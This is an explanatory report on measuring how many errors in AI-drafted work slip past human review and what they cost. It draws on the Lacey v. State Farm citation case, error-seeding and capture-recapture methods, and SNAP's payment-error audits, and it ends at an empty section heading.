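# Measuring the cost of AI errors that pass unnoticed through an organisation's work

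## What has to be measured

Organisations now use generative AI to draft legal briefs, software, consulting reports, clinical notes and other routine work. A person usually reads each draft before it goes out but misses some of the mistakes, and a court, customer or patient then relies on the flawed work. To estimate the cost of these missed mistakes, an organisation has to know how many get through, how many would have got through if people had done the same work without AI, and what each one costs after someone has relied on it. Ordinary management accounts rarely include any of these figures. They do tend to include an estimate of the hours saved, so managers have a figure for the tool's benefit but only anecdotes about its errors.

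A *material error* is an error that the person responsible for the work would have sent back if they had seen it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses much the same criterion and gives a wrong figure, a failing test and a fabricated citation as examples. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) likewise takes the human expert's yes-or-no verdict as the standard. This definition excludes typos and matters of taste, but it also makes the count depend on one person's standard.

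Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that turn a medical consultation into a clinical note. They had AI models judge a long list of candidate errors, then repeated part of the exercise with the same model, evidence and settings but a different instruction. When told to refute every candidate it defensibly could, the model upheld 9.3% of them. Under a more lenient instruction, it upheld 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. An organisation therefore has to write down its standard before it counts errors, and apply the same standard to work done with and without AI.

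### One document from draft to use

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, C.D. Cal. (2025), an insurance case in the federal trial court for central California, lawyers at two firms missed every chance to catch an error in a brief. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline containing legal research. He sent it to co-counsel at K&L Gates, who did not know he had used AI and did not ask. They worked the research into a ten-page brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before they filed it with Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed special master for a dispute over privileged documents.

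Wilner looked up the authorities because they interested him, and could not confirm two of them. He emailed the lawyers, who removed those two and resubmitted the brief the same day with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. The remaining errors emerged only after he ordered a fuller explanation. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

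A citation check before filing would have taken the firms some staff time. Missing the errors cost more and affected more people. Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 was for his own work on the matter. The defence put its fees for its brief and the hearing at nearly $25,000 and recovered $5,000, though it would have had to write a brief anyway. The client, whom Wilner held not at fault, lost the discovery relief she was seeking. Wilner also wrote that he had nearly included the false authorities in a judicial order, where readers would have had much less reason to doubt them.

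| Stage | Who can catch an error | How it passes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The author, against the sources | The author forwards the output unread | The organisation, in minutes of checking |
| Review | A colleague or supervisor | The reviewer assumes that the author checked | The organisation, in review and repair time |
| Use | The client, court or patient, or an opponent | The recipient relies on it | The recipient first, and the organisation if the recipient traces the loss and claims |
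| Correction | Whoever rechecks the whole document | The organisation fixes only what the recipient pointed out | Both sides, and sometimes third parties |

People may skip a check that a policy manual requires, or the check may not work. Sullivan & Cromwell, a large Wall Street law firm, instructed its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The firm still filed a bankruptcy motion with fabricated citations, and admitted that its standard review had missed them, as Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reported. Lawyers at an opposing firm found the errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Anyone estimating how many errors get through needs to measure how well the check works in everyday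 practice.

### The rates and the two identities

The *draft error rate* is the share of AI drafts that contain a material error before anyone checks them. The *detection rate* of a check is the share of material errors that it finds, and its *miss rate* is the share that pass, or one minus the detection rate. The *escape rate* is the share of released outputs that still contain a material error after all checks. Then:

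escape rate = draft error rate × miss rate

If a fifth of drafts contain an error and the reviewer misses half of those, a tenth of what goes out is wrong. The annual bill follows:

yearly cost = volume × escape rate × mean severity

*Severity* is the cost of one escaped error. It varies from error to error, and a few ruinous errors can cost more than hundreds of minor ones, so the mean can mislead if it is reported without the distribution.

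The first identity is exact only when a faulty draft has one material error and whoever finds it fixes it correctly. The *Lacey* brief had about nine such errors. If a draft has three errors and a reviewer has an even chance of catching each one independently, the reviewer will miss at least one seven times in eight. So if the escape rate is measured per document, the miss rate must be measured per document too.

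The identity also assumes that repaired drafts go out. Some systems instead hold back a failed draft and give the task to a person. In the example above, the system would then release nine-tenths of the drafts, including the wrong tenth, so the error rate among AI releases would be 11%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* uses this rate, wrong releases divided by all releases, and finds that a stricter automatic check need not lower it, because the check holds back good answers as well as bad ones.

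A second reviewer helps less than you would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. Two people who each miss half the errors will together miss a quarter only if their misses are unrelated, but some errors, such as a well-formed citation to a nonexistent case, look right to both.

The miss rate may also rise as the draft error rate falls. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a reviewer weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of an escape, and so checks less as drafts improve. The escape rate then stays level as the AI improves, until drafts are good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. This simple model has not been tested on people, but it is a reason not to assume that halving the draft error rate will halve the escape rate.

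### Three costs that need separate columns

Manufacturers faced the same accounting problem decades ago. Ron Basu's *The Green Six Sigma Handbook* (2023), in an extract from Taylor & Francis, traces the analysis of quality costs to Juran in 1951 and its standard categories to Feigenbaum in 1956. The American quality society ASQ's reference page, *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, lists the costs of prevention, appraisal (checking), internal failure (defects the producer finds before delivery) and external failure (defects found after delivery). For AI drafts, the last three are the cost of checking all output, the cost of repairing the errors the check caught, and the consequences of the errors it missed.

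The first thing to measure is the effort of checking, which the organisation spends on every document it checks, right or wrong. A more accurate tool does not necessarily reduce it. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured the *review burden*, the share of AI output that a person must check to keep the remaining errors within a set limit, here 1% of individual items. He ran six document-heavy tasks of the kind that financial firms do on four AI models. A plain tool was right on 96.2% of items, but a person still had to review everything because the tool did not show where to look first. When the tool also had to cite its sources and give a confidence level, accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.8%, but the review burden fell to 49%. The remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations, so reviewing less carried some risk. Most of the test documents were also synthetic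 and cleaner than real ones.

Repair is usually the smallest of the three and the easiest to confuse with the last. Lijo admits that his own earlier benchmark confused them, counting only the time to redo the work as the cost of errors that had shipped. In his replacement, two analysts receive the same AI draft of a financial brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. The first checks it, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The second thinks it looks fine and finishes in six. The second analyst saves twenty-eight minutes of checking and repair but sends out two wrong figures, whose cost is, in Lijo's words, "paid by someone, often someone else".

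Some of that cost comes back to the same office. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose AI-assisted tasks need a short review and occasionally return for long rework. In its formula, the average wait before a task gets attention depends on the average of the squared task time, so rare long jobs have a large effect. If tasks arrive at random, one every two hours on average, and each takes exactly one hour by hand, the average wait is half an hour. If AI cuts the work to a twelve-minute review, but one task in twenty comes back for ten hours of repair, average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 42, while the average wait rises to about two hours.

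The worked example from here on is an invented firm, and all its numbers are made up. The firm issues 20,000 AI-drafted client memoranda a year, and one reviewer reads each of them. Each memorandum saves half an hour of staff time at $100 an hour, or $50, for a total of $1.0 million a year. This total counts only staff time up to release, not anything that happens to a client afterwards. Each additional percentage point on the escape rate puts 200 more faulty memoranda in clients' hands every year.

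### The comparison with unaided work

Some of those 200 might have been faulty anyway, since people who write memoranda without AI also make mistakes, and their reviewers miss some of them. AI's contribution is the *excess escape rate*, which is the escape rate with AI minus the escape rate of the same work done without it.

Errors can pass unnoticed at a high rate in work done without AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 uncontested debt-collection cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had ruled for the creditor. They found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have resulted in a lower sum, and 32% had errors that called for an amended filing before judgment. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, and a case file is about 55 pages long. In a random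 sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court rejected none of the 92 on the requirements in the audit.

The same team then gave 66 law students similar files, and gave half the students an AI assistant that recommended a finding on each legal requirement and cited the passage behind it. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. There were fewer errors with AI than without, so the excess was negative. The unaided students, who had ten minutes a case and a checklist, were also far stricter than the court, rejecting 73% of the seriously defective cases in their sample. The result therefore depends on which unaided work is used as the baseline. For a decision to deploy, that should be the organisation's current work at its current pace.

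In live use at clinics, the excess has been negative. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared visits with and without an advisory tool at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, and found 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. During an earlier induction period, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the way the clinics introduced the tool seems to have mattered a good deal. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports on a later randomised trial of an AI support tool, with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, which found better decisions but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes. Calculating a cost or a saving requires the severity of the errors as well as the excess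 escape rate.

The excess can also be large and positive. Lijo re-reads an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Unaided consultants got it wrong 15.5% of the time, compared with 29.4% for those with GPT-4 and 40.0% for those who had also received an overview of prompting. Both AI groups were faster. In the court and clinic studies, the AI advised people who made the decision themselves. That arrangement is more favourable than having a person approve an AI's draft, so the results may not carry over to drafting. Where the excess is positive, whether to use AI depends on the *break-even error cost*, the cost per extra escaped error at which the savings from using AI disappear.

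### Volume

The number of errors that escape depends on how many documents an organisation releases as well as on the rate per document. Suppose an organisation releases 10,000 documents a year and 2% contain a material error, which makes 200 escaped errors. If AI then triples the output and halves the escape rate, 1% of 30,000 documents contain an error, and the total rises to 300. Escaped errors fall only if the escape rate drops by a larger factor than the volume rises. Documents that nobody would have written without AI have no unaided version to compare with, so all of their errors and benefits count as extra.

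Naito (2026) gathers evidence in *Flow-by-Flow* that submissions are rising where anyone may submit work. Researchers who adopted language models posted between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, depending on field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. The trade press linked the jump to AI drafting.

More documents also mean less attention for each, unless the organisation adds reviewers. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had per application. They searched less, granted more patents, and the patents they granted were of lower average validity. When volume grows faster than reviewing capacity, the miss rate rises too, so the number of errors that escape review grows faster than output. Naito limits his argument to fields where anyone can submit work. A firm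 whose clients order the memoranda has more control over its volume, though it can still use the hours it saves to take more orders.

### Why nobody has the count

Corrections, complaints and court orders record only the errors that someone catches. In Naito's notation, an institution with volume V, error probability p and detection probability d observes Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). A log of 50 caught errors could equally come from a reviewer who found 90% of the errors and missed about six, or from one who found 10% and missed 450. If the log contains fewer errors the following year, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

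A list of known failures can leave out many others, even in hospitals, which have staff whose job is to keep one. The inspector general of the US health department searched the records of 770 Medicare patients and identified 299 harm events, then asked the hospitals about 266 of them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 49% were in no hospital reporting system. Staff often had not considered the event to be harm, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that rules required hospitals to report 15 of the captured events to outside authorities, and they reported five. These harms came from medical care in general, with no AI involved, and the inspector general's 299 events are also only the ones detected, though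 by a more determined search.

On the day the *Lacey* brief was filed, the list of known errors had two entries, and the firms corrected the brief as though the list were complete. *Detection lag*, the time between the release of an error and its discovery, was only hours for those two because the reader happened to look up the cases. But a client may put a memorandum away and act on it three years later, or never, so the most recent year's count of known errors will nearly always be too low.

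The invented firm can work out its $1.0 million from timesheets, but it knows of only those escaped errors that a client has complained about. It would have to look for the others, using one of three methods. In a *blind audit*, independent reviewers re-check a random sample of released work without knowing whether AI had a part in it. *Error seeding* means planting known errors to see what share a check finds. *Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two independent searches to estimate how many errors both missed.

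## How to count errors that nobody reported

A blind audit of released work gives an estimate of the escape rate. Auditors miss errors too, but error seeding and capture-recapture can show roughly how many.

### The blind audit

An audit starts from a complete list of what the organisation released in some period, including rushed work that skipped the usual review. A random number generator then picks which documents to check. If managers can choose them, or swap one out because its file is a mess, the audit will measure errors only in the work they are happy to show.

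Some kinds of work warrant a larger share of the audit sample than their share of the firm's output. Suppose a tenth of a firm's memoranda concern tax, and the auditors make these half of the sample because tax errors are expensive. If they find errors in 6% of the sampled tax memoranda and 1% of the others, weighting each rate by that group's share of all the firm's memoranda gives an escape rate of 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%. An unweighted average over the sample would give 3.5%.

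Before auditors open any documents, they need a written rule for what counts as a material error and whether to count individual errors or documents with at least one. It helps to have two auditors first mark the same fifty documents separately, compare their verdicts and rewrite the rule where they disagree. Those fifty documents then stay out of the results.

Lijo applies the audit to finished work from both groups, with and without AI. Someone outside the audit team has to remove file names, drafting histories, reviewers' initials and any record of a complaint, and then shuffle the two groups together so that the auditors don't know which is which. Otherwise auditors who expect AI to make things up will look harder at the AI work and find more errors in it. A draft's style can still reveal which group it came from, so someone should ask the auditors at the end to guess each document's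 group. If they guess much better than chance, the comparison between the groups is less reliable.

The documents written without AI should be of the same kind and from the same months as those written with it. Ideally the firm chooses at random which jobs staff draft without AI, since staff who choose for themselves may give AI the easy ones.

An auditor who has the same materials as the reviewer, and the same few minutes, will tend to miss the same errors. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, describes a light check and a thorough one in SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. In one state, experienced caseworkers who checked cases before payment spent under five minutes on each and looked only at income. The auditors who later measure the error rate re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information.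 If an applicant never mentioned a job, the application probably won't show it, so only the thorough check has much chance of finding it.

The invented firm audits 600 AI-assisted memoranda and 600 that its staff drafted unaided. The auditors find a material error in 12 of the AI-assisted memoranda (2.0%) and 6 of the unaided ones (1.0%). These samples are too small to establish that AI doubles the escape rate, because another random 600 AI-assisted memoranda could easily have contained 8 errors or 17. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works well when events are rare, runs from about 1.1% to 3.5% for the AI-assisted work. For the difference of 1.0 point, the interval is about −0.4 to +2.4 points. The audit is therefore compatible with AI adding no errors or adding more than two per hundred memoranda.

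To plan a more decisive audit, the firm needs to know how many documents per group, n, would give it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*) at the usual 5% significance level. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, then approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For rates of 2% and 1%, n is about 2,300. With 600 in each group, the firm had about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small differences need large samples. Distinguishing 1.5% from 1.0% takes about 7,700 documents in each group.

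The firm could audit 600 documents from each group every quarter and pool the results after a year, provided the tool and the rule stay much the same. The formula treats each document as independent. If one faulty template put the same mistake into forty memoranda, the sample contains less information than the same number of independent documents would.

Sometimes an organisation only needs to know whether the share of faulty documents is below some limit, q. If the true share were exactly q, the chance that k audited documents would all be clean would be (1 − q)^k. Setting that chance to 5% gives k = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q), which is about 3/q. So about 300 clean audits, with no faults found, show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%. Lijo works through a case in which checking drafts stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of them are faulty. Showing that the share is below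 that level takes 352 audited drafts, all of them clean.

If the auditors find one error, the requirement rises to about 4.7/q, or roughly 470 documents for a limit of 1%. The firm also has to set the sample size in advance, because a team that starts counting again after every error will eventually get an error-free sample, whatever the true error rate.

### Error seeding

The firm's 12 and 6 are only the errors that its auditors found. To learn what share they find, the firm can plant some errors itself:

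1. A colleague who will not take part in the audit copies some finished memoranda and puts one known error into each copy, such as a changed figure, a misapplied rule or a missing warning.
2. The colleague mixes the copies into the audit sample. The auditors may know that some documents contain planted errors, but not which ones or how many.
3. The colleague compares the auditors' findings with the list of planted errors. A hit counts only if the auditors identified the planted error itself, since they may have failed the document for some other reason.
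4. The colleague removes every copy, and a second person checks the removals against the list, so that no planted error reaches a client.

The auditors find 80 of 100 seeded errors. If they are equally good at finding natural errors, the 12 they found are 80% of those present, so the true number is 15. Dividing both measured rates by 0.8 gives 2.5% with AI and 1.25% without.

| | AI-assisted | Unaided | Difference |
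|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty memoranda found in 600 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Measured escape rate | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 point |
| 95% interval | 1.1% to 3.5% | 0.5% to 2.2% | −0.4 to +2.4 points |
| Rate corrected for auditors' misses | 2.5% | 1.25% | 1.25 points |

At the corrected rate, the firm sends out about 500 faulty memoranda a year, some 250 more than unaided drafting would have produced. The interval for the difference also widens, to between about −0.5 and +3.0 points. The 80% is an estimate too, with an interval from 71% to 87%, but that range only moves the corrected rate of 2.5% to between 2.3% and 2.8%. The number of memoranda in the audit affects the uncertainty far more. The zero-failure rule needs the same correction, so these auditors would have to check about 375 memoranda and find no errors to show that a rate is below 1%.

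All of this assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 kinds of error, and ran the papers through eleven AI set-ups, including two commercial review tools. The best set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the eleven set-ups found 93.

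For each of the seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted something a careful reader would expect to see. For example, he removed one paper's statements about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion.

Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, so the ranking is probably out of date, but the way he made the errors is of more lasting interest. His first errors were so basic that the models found almost all of them. He needed several more rounds, and had to delete text, to produce errors that the models missed. The detection rate therefore depended heavily on how much work he put into the errors. Litvak also mentions similar work by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, which planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The group's best set-up found 71.6% of the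 errors.

Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. Someone who changes a figure in a finished memorandum often leaves a contradiction behind, in a total or in the conclusion, whereas an author who began with the wrong figure will have carried it through consistently. People also plant the mistakes they can think of, which are the ones auditors think to look for. And reviewers will have removed many of the obvious natural errors before the work was released.

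If the auditors find only 60% of natural errors, the firm's escape rate with AI is 3.3%. The comparison with unaided work is also distorted if they spot human mistakes more reliably than AI ones. If they detect 80% of errors in unaided work and 60% in AI work, the excess escape rate would be 2.1 points instead of 1.25. It therefore makes sense to seed with real errors from both kinds of work, taken from past audits and complaints, and to report the detection rate separately for each type. Somebody has already found these errors, though, so they may be easier to detect than those nobody has found.

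Litvak considers correcting for this by weighting each type of error by the inverse of its catch rate. If systems catch a tenth of the errors of one type, each caught error would count as ten. But the method fails for a type that no system catches, because there are no caught errors to multiply.

### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. For documents, two people separately search the same batch for errors, then compare their lists.

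Suppose the batch contains N errors. Searcher A finds a share a of them, and searcher B a share b. If A's finding an error makes it neither more nor less likely that B will find it, they both find a share ab. A's list then has Na errors, B's has Nb, and Nab errors are on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap recovers the total:

(Na × Nb) / Nab = N

Say A finds 30 errors in a batch of drafts, B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 errors. This is because B found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the errors, then B's 24 are 60% of 40. Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so by this estimate they missed about 4. The estimate is rough because the lists are short, and the total could plausibly be anything from 36 to about 45.

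False alarms raise the estimate. If 6 of the 30 errors A reported were not errors, and B did not report them, the estimate should have been 24 × 24 / 18 = 32. The estimate also rises if nobody notices that two differently worded comments describe the same error, because that reduces the counted overlap.

A more serious problem is that some errors are hard for everyone to find. Imagine 100 errors, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. Each searcher has a 90% chance of finding any easy error and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 45 easy errors and 5 hard ones, 50 in all. They have about 41 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula estimates the total number of errors as 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The searchers have found 59 different errors between them, so they conclude that 2 are left, when 41 are.

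Although neither searcher copied from the other, the estimate is too low because the errors that A was likely to find were also the ones that B was likely to find. In general, the estimate is about N × ab / (ab + c), where N is the true number of errors, a and b are the two searchers' average chances of finding an error, and c is the covariance between their chances of finding each error. When the searchers tend to miss the same errors, c is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, ab is 0.25 and c is 0.16, so the estimate is 61% of the true total.

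Litvak knew how many errors he had planted, so his test can show how large the shortfall might be. He ran the general-purpose models three times on the papers, and the repeat runs found nothing new. If two runs of the best model each find the same 71 errors, the formula estimates a total of 71 × 71 / 71 = 71 errors, with none unseen, although 29 remain.

Using different systems helps because they caught partly different errors. But no system listed the seven omissions, so these could not affect any number in the formula. Even if the systems had found all the other errors independently of one another, the estimate would have been about 93.

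It is therefore safest to treat the result as a minimum and to choose searchers who work in different ways. One might trace every statement in a memorandum to its source, while the other lists what a sound answer to the client's question would have to contain and looks for what is missing. Planting a few omissions in the batch will test whether either searcher can find them. If neither can, the estimate does not cover omissions.

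### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors also report errors that do not exist. Litvak did not measure how often this happened in his test. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right.

Marking work against an official answer key can still miscount errors, because the key can be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and marked them against answers from the experts who supplied the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong, but checking with the experts revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. After the final runs, the team also found that two questions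 had left some conventions open, and it widened the key to allow for the agents' choices.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by an AI model on six physics tests. In 194 cases the question or the answer key was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. The model was at fault in only 19. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, an equal quantity. After the physicists repaired the faulty questions on a condensed matter physics test and dropped only one, the model's error rate on that test fell from 39% to about 13%.

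These are hard questions for a very able model, which is where one would expect the key to be at fault most often. But false alarms also matter in routine work if real errors are rare. Suppose the firm's auditors wrongly fail one sound memorandum in 200. Then about 3 of their 12 AI-assisted errors are false. The correction for both kinds of mistake is:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

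This gives about 1.9% with AI and 0.6% without, instead of 2.5% and 1.25%. The difference barely changes, from 1.25 points to 1.26, because the false alarms affect both groups about equally. That is a good reason to have the same auditors check the unaided work.

Another reviewer who does not know whether AI was involved can settle disputed findings. But if the firm rechecks only the documents that failed, its count of errors can only go down. For four of their six tests, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which graders had rejected all the model's attempts, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong answer key. The firm should also recheck a random share of the 588 AI-assisted memoranda that passed.

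### An audit that runs every year

SNAP's quality-control system checks its auditors' work in this way nationwide. State agencies decide who is eligible and how much each household gets. Every month, their own auditors review a random sample of cases, which adds up to about 50,000 a year across all states. The US Department of Agriculture then reviews about half of these again, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*. Federal regulations, in eCFR's *Federal monitoring*, set a minimum second sample of 150 to 400 cases for most purposes, depending on a state's caseload. A state that disagrees with a federal finding can take the case to an arbitrator who had no direct part in the review.

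USDA uses the second review to correct the first. For overpayments, eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance* gives the formula:

y′ = y + b(X − x)

Here y is the average overpayment that federal reviewers find in the cases they re-check, x is the state's average for those cases, and X is the state's average for its full sample. The coefficient b is how much the federal finding tends to rise for each extra dollar in the state's finding. Suppose a state finds an average overpayment of $12 in its full sample and $10 in the re-checked cases, where federal reviewers find $14. If b is 0.9, the corrected average is 14 + 0.9 × (12 − 10), or $15.80.

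USDA bases its estimate on the second review and uses the state's larger sample to adjust for chance in which cases it re-checked. It repeats the calculation for underpayments, divides both results by the average benefit and adds them together. A firm could do much the same with a quick check of 2,000 memoranda and a thorough audit of 300 of them.

However, the federal reviewers start from the state's review records, so they may accept the state's reasoning and repeat its mistakes. The two reviews are therefore not independent enough for a reliable capture-recapture estimate.

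In June, USDA (2026) announced that the latest national payment error rate, for fiscal year 2025, was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. The rate was 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). It is a share of dollars, not of cases, and most of the errors are unintentional.

The rate also depends on what USDA counts as an error. Discrepancies of up to $58 a month currently do not count, according to *What to Know About the SNAP PER*, a guide from the association of state human-services agencies (APHSA). But reviewers may use information that was not available when the caseworker made the decision, so a decision that was correct on the evidence at the time can count as an error. Using later information is a reasonable way to measure misspent money, but it is unfair to judge the caseworker by the result.

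In the 2013 fiscal year the national rate was 3.2%, then a record low. The USDA Office of Inspector General reported in 2015 that this figure was too low. The rate was low partly because USDA had raised the tolerance for errors from $25 to $50 in 2012. The inspectors also found that states were tampering with the results. States could earn bonuses for low error rates and faced penalties for high ones. In all eight states they visited, consultants or internal committees had found ways to explain errors away before the state reported them.

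USDA's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023) recounts that USDA then examined all 53 state agencies and could validate the quality-control systems of only 11. An earlier USDA study had found states improperly marking cases as incomplete, which kept errors out of the rate. USDA published no national rate for 2015 or 2016. Eight states later settled claims with the Justice Department, and Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. USDA has since regained confidence in the data. Chohlas-Wood notes that error rates rose substantially after the pandemic, but the 3.2% figure is too unreliable to show how far accuracy has fallen since 2013.

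States now have even more to gain from a low count. A 2025 law will make states with error rates of 6% or more pay between 5% and 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. In December 2026, governors and eight other groups asked Congress to delay the penalties, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (2026). A firm that ties managers' bonuses to the escape rate gives them a similar reason to explain errors away, so the auditors should not report to those managers.

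## Why reviewers miss AI errors, and how to test them

The invented firm's audit put its escape rate at 2.5%, but an audit of released work can't show whether the drafts or the reviewers are at fault. A reviewer who catches most of the errors in poor drafts can miss as many as one who catches none in good drafts. The firm has to test the review step separately before it spends money on better drafts or better checking.

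### Testing the review step

Auditors estimate the draft error rate by examining a random sample of drafts before any reviewer sees them, using the same written rule they apply to released work. The detection rate comes from error seeding, with the planted errors now going to the ordinary reviewers in their usual queue. A colleague who holds the list of planted errors corrects any that the reviewers miss before the work goes out. Reviewers should not be able to tell that an error was planted. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, and the researchers put errors in the plans but avoided creating mismatches between a plan and its draft.

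At the firm, 10% of drafts contain a material error, and reviewers find 75 of 100 seeded errors. The miss rate is 25%, so the escape rate is 10% × 25% = 2.5%, which agrees with the audit. If the seeding test had given 1%, the most likely explanation would be that the seeded errors were easier to find than the natural ones. The match is only rough evidence because, with 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 66% to 82%, which puts the escape rate between 1.8% and 3.4%.

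The firm can also measure how often reviewers catch natural errors. Auditors read copies of some drafts before review, keep their findings to themselves, and later compare them with what the reviewer changed. This takes more work, because the auditors have to read about ten drafts to find one faulty one, but nobody has to invent a realistic mistake.

With these figures, the firm could halve its escape rate by halving the draft error rate to 5%, or by raising the detection rate from 75% to 87.5%. The first option works only if reviewers keep checking as carefully once the drafts improve, and they may have good reason to check less carefully.

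### How much checking is worth the time

Lijo takes his model of checking from the mathematics of search, which B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946. If a draft contains an error, the chance that a reviewer finds it within V minutes is:

detection rate = 1 − exp(−V/k)

Here k is the mean time a reviewer takes to find an error. If k is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so they find fewer new errors with each extra minute.

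Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and letting it escape costs c minutes of somebody's time later on. The expected cost of checking a draft and dealing with any error in it is then:

V + q × [R × (1 − exp(−V/k)) + c × exp(−V/k)]

Finding an error replaces the cost c with the smaller cost R, and so saves c − R minutes. At the start of the check, the reviewer finds errors at a rate of q/k per minute, so a minute of checking saves about q(c − R)/k minutes. That is more than the minute it costs only if:

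q > k/(c − R)

With k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If a smaller share of drafts is faulty, checking them takes more time than it saves.

If more are faulty, the reviewer should keep going until another minute of checking would save only one minute. That happens when the share of drafts with an error still in them has fallen to k/(c − R), which is the threshold again. The starting share q affects how long it takes to get there, but not where the reviewer stops. The best checking time works out as k × ln(q ÷ threshold), which gives these figures for the same costs:

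| Draft error rate | Best checking time | Detection rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Cutting the draft error rate from 10% to 1% saves eleven and a half minutes per draft, but the client receives as many errors as before. The detection rate also falls sharply, although no reviewer has become careless. In this case, a firm would be needlessly alarmed to see its reviewers find only 15 of 100 seeded errors.

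The result depends on several assumptions. A draft has at most one material error, and repairs always work. The reviewer knows the draft error rate, counts the whole cost of a missed error even if a client bears it, and decides in advance how long to check. No amount of checking can completely rule out a remaining error.

Lijo relaxes some of these assumptions. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the escape rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are faulty and 0.84% when 2% are, so it rises slightly as drafts improve. With differently shaped detection curves, the escape rate also no longer stays constant as drafts improve.

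The assumption about the reviewer's freedom to choose matters most in practice. If the firm requires reviewers to look up every citation and recalculate every figure, and they do it, the detection rate for those errors stays the same however good the drafts become. Undetected errors then fall in proportion to the draft error rate, but the firm loses some of the time savings.

Making errors quicker to find should reduce both checking time and the escape rate. The model predicts that if drafts came with links to their sources and k fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for drafts with a 10% error rate would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the escape rate would halve to 0.42%. Nobody has yet tested this prediction in this form.

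### Checking too little for good reasons and bad

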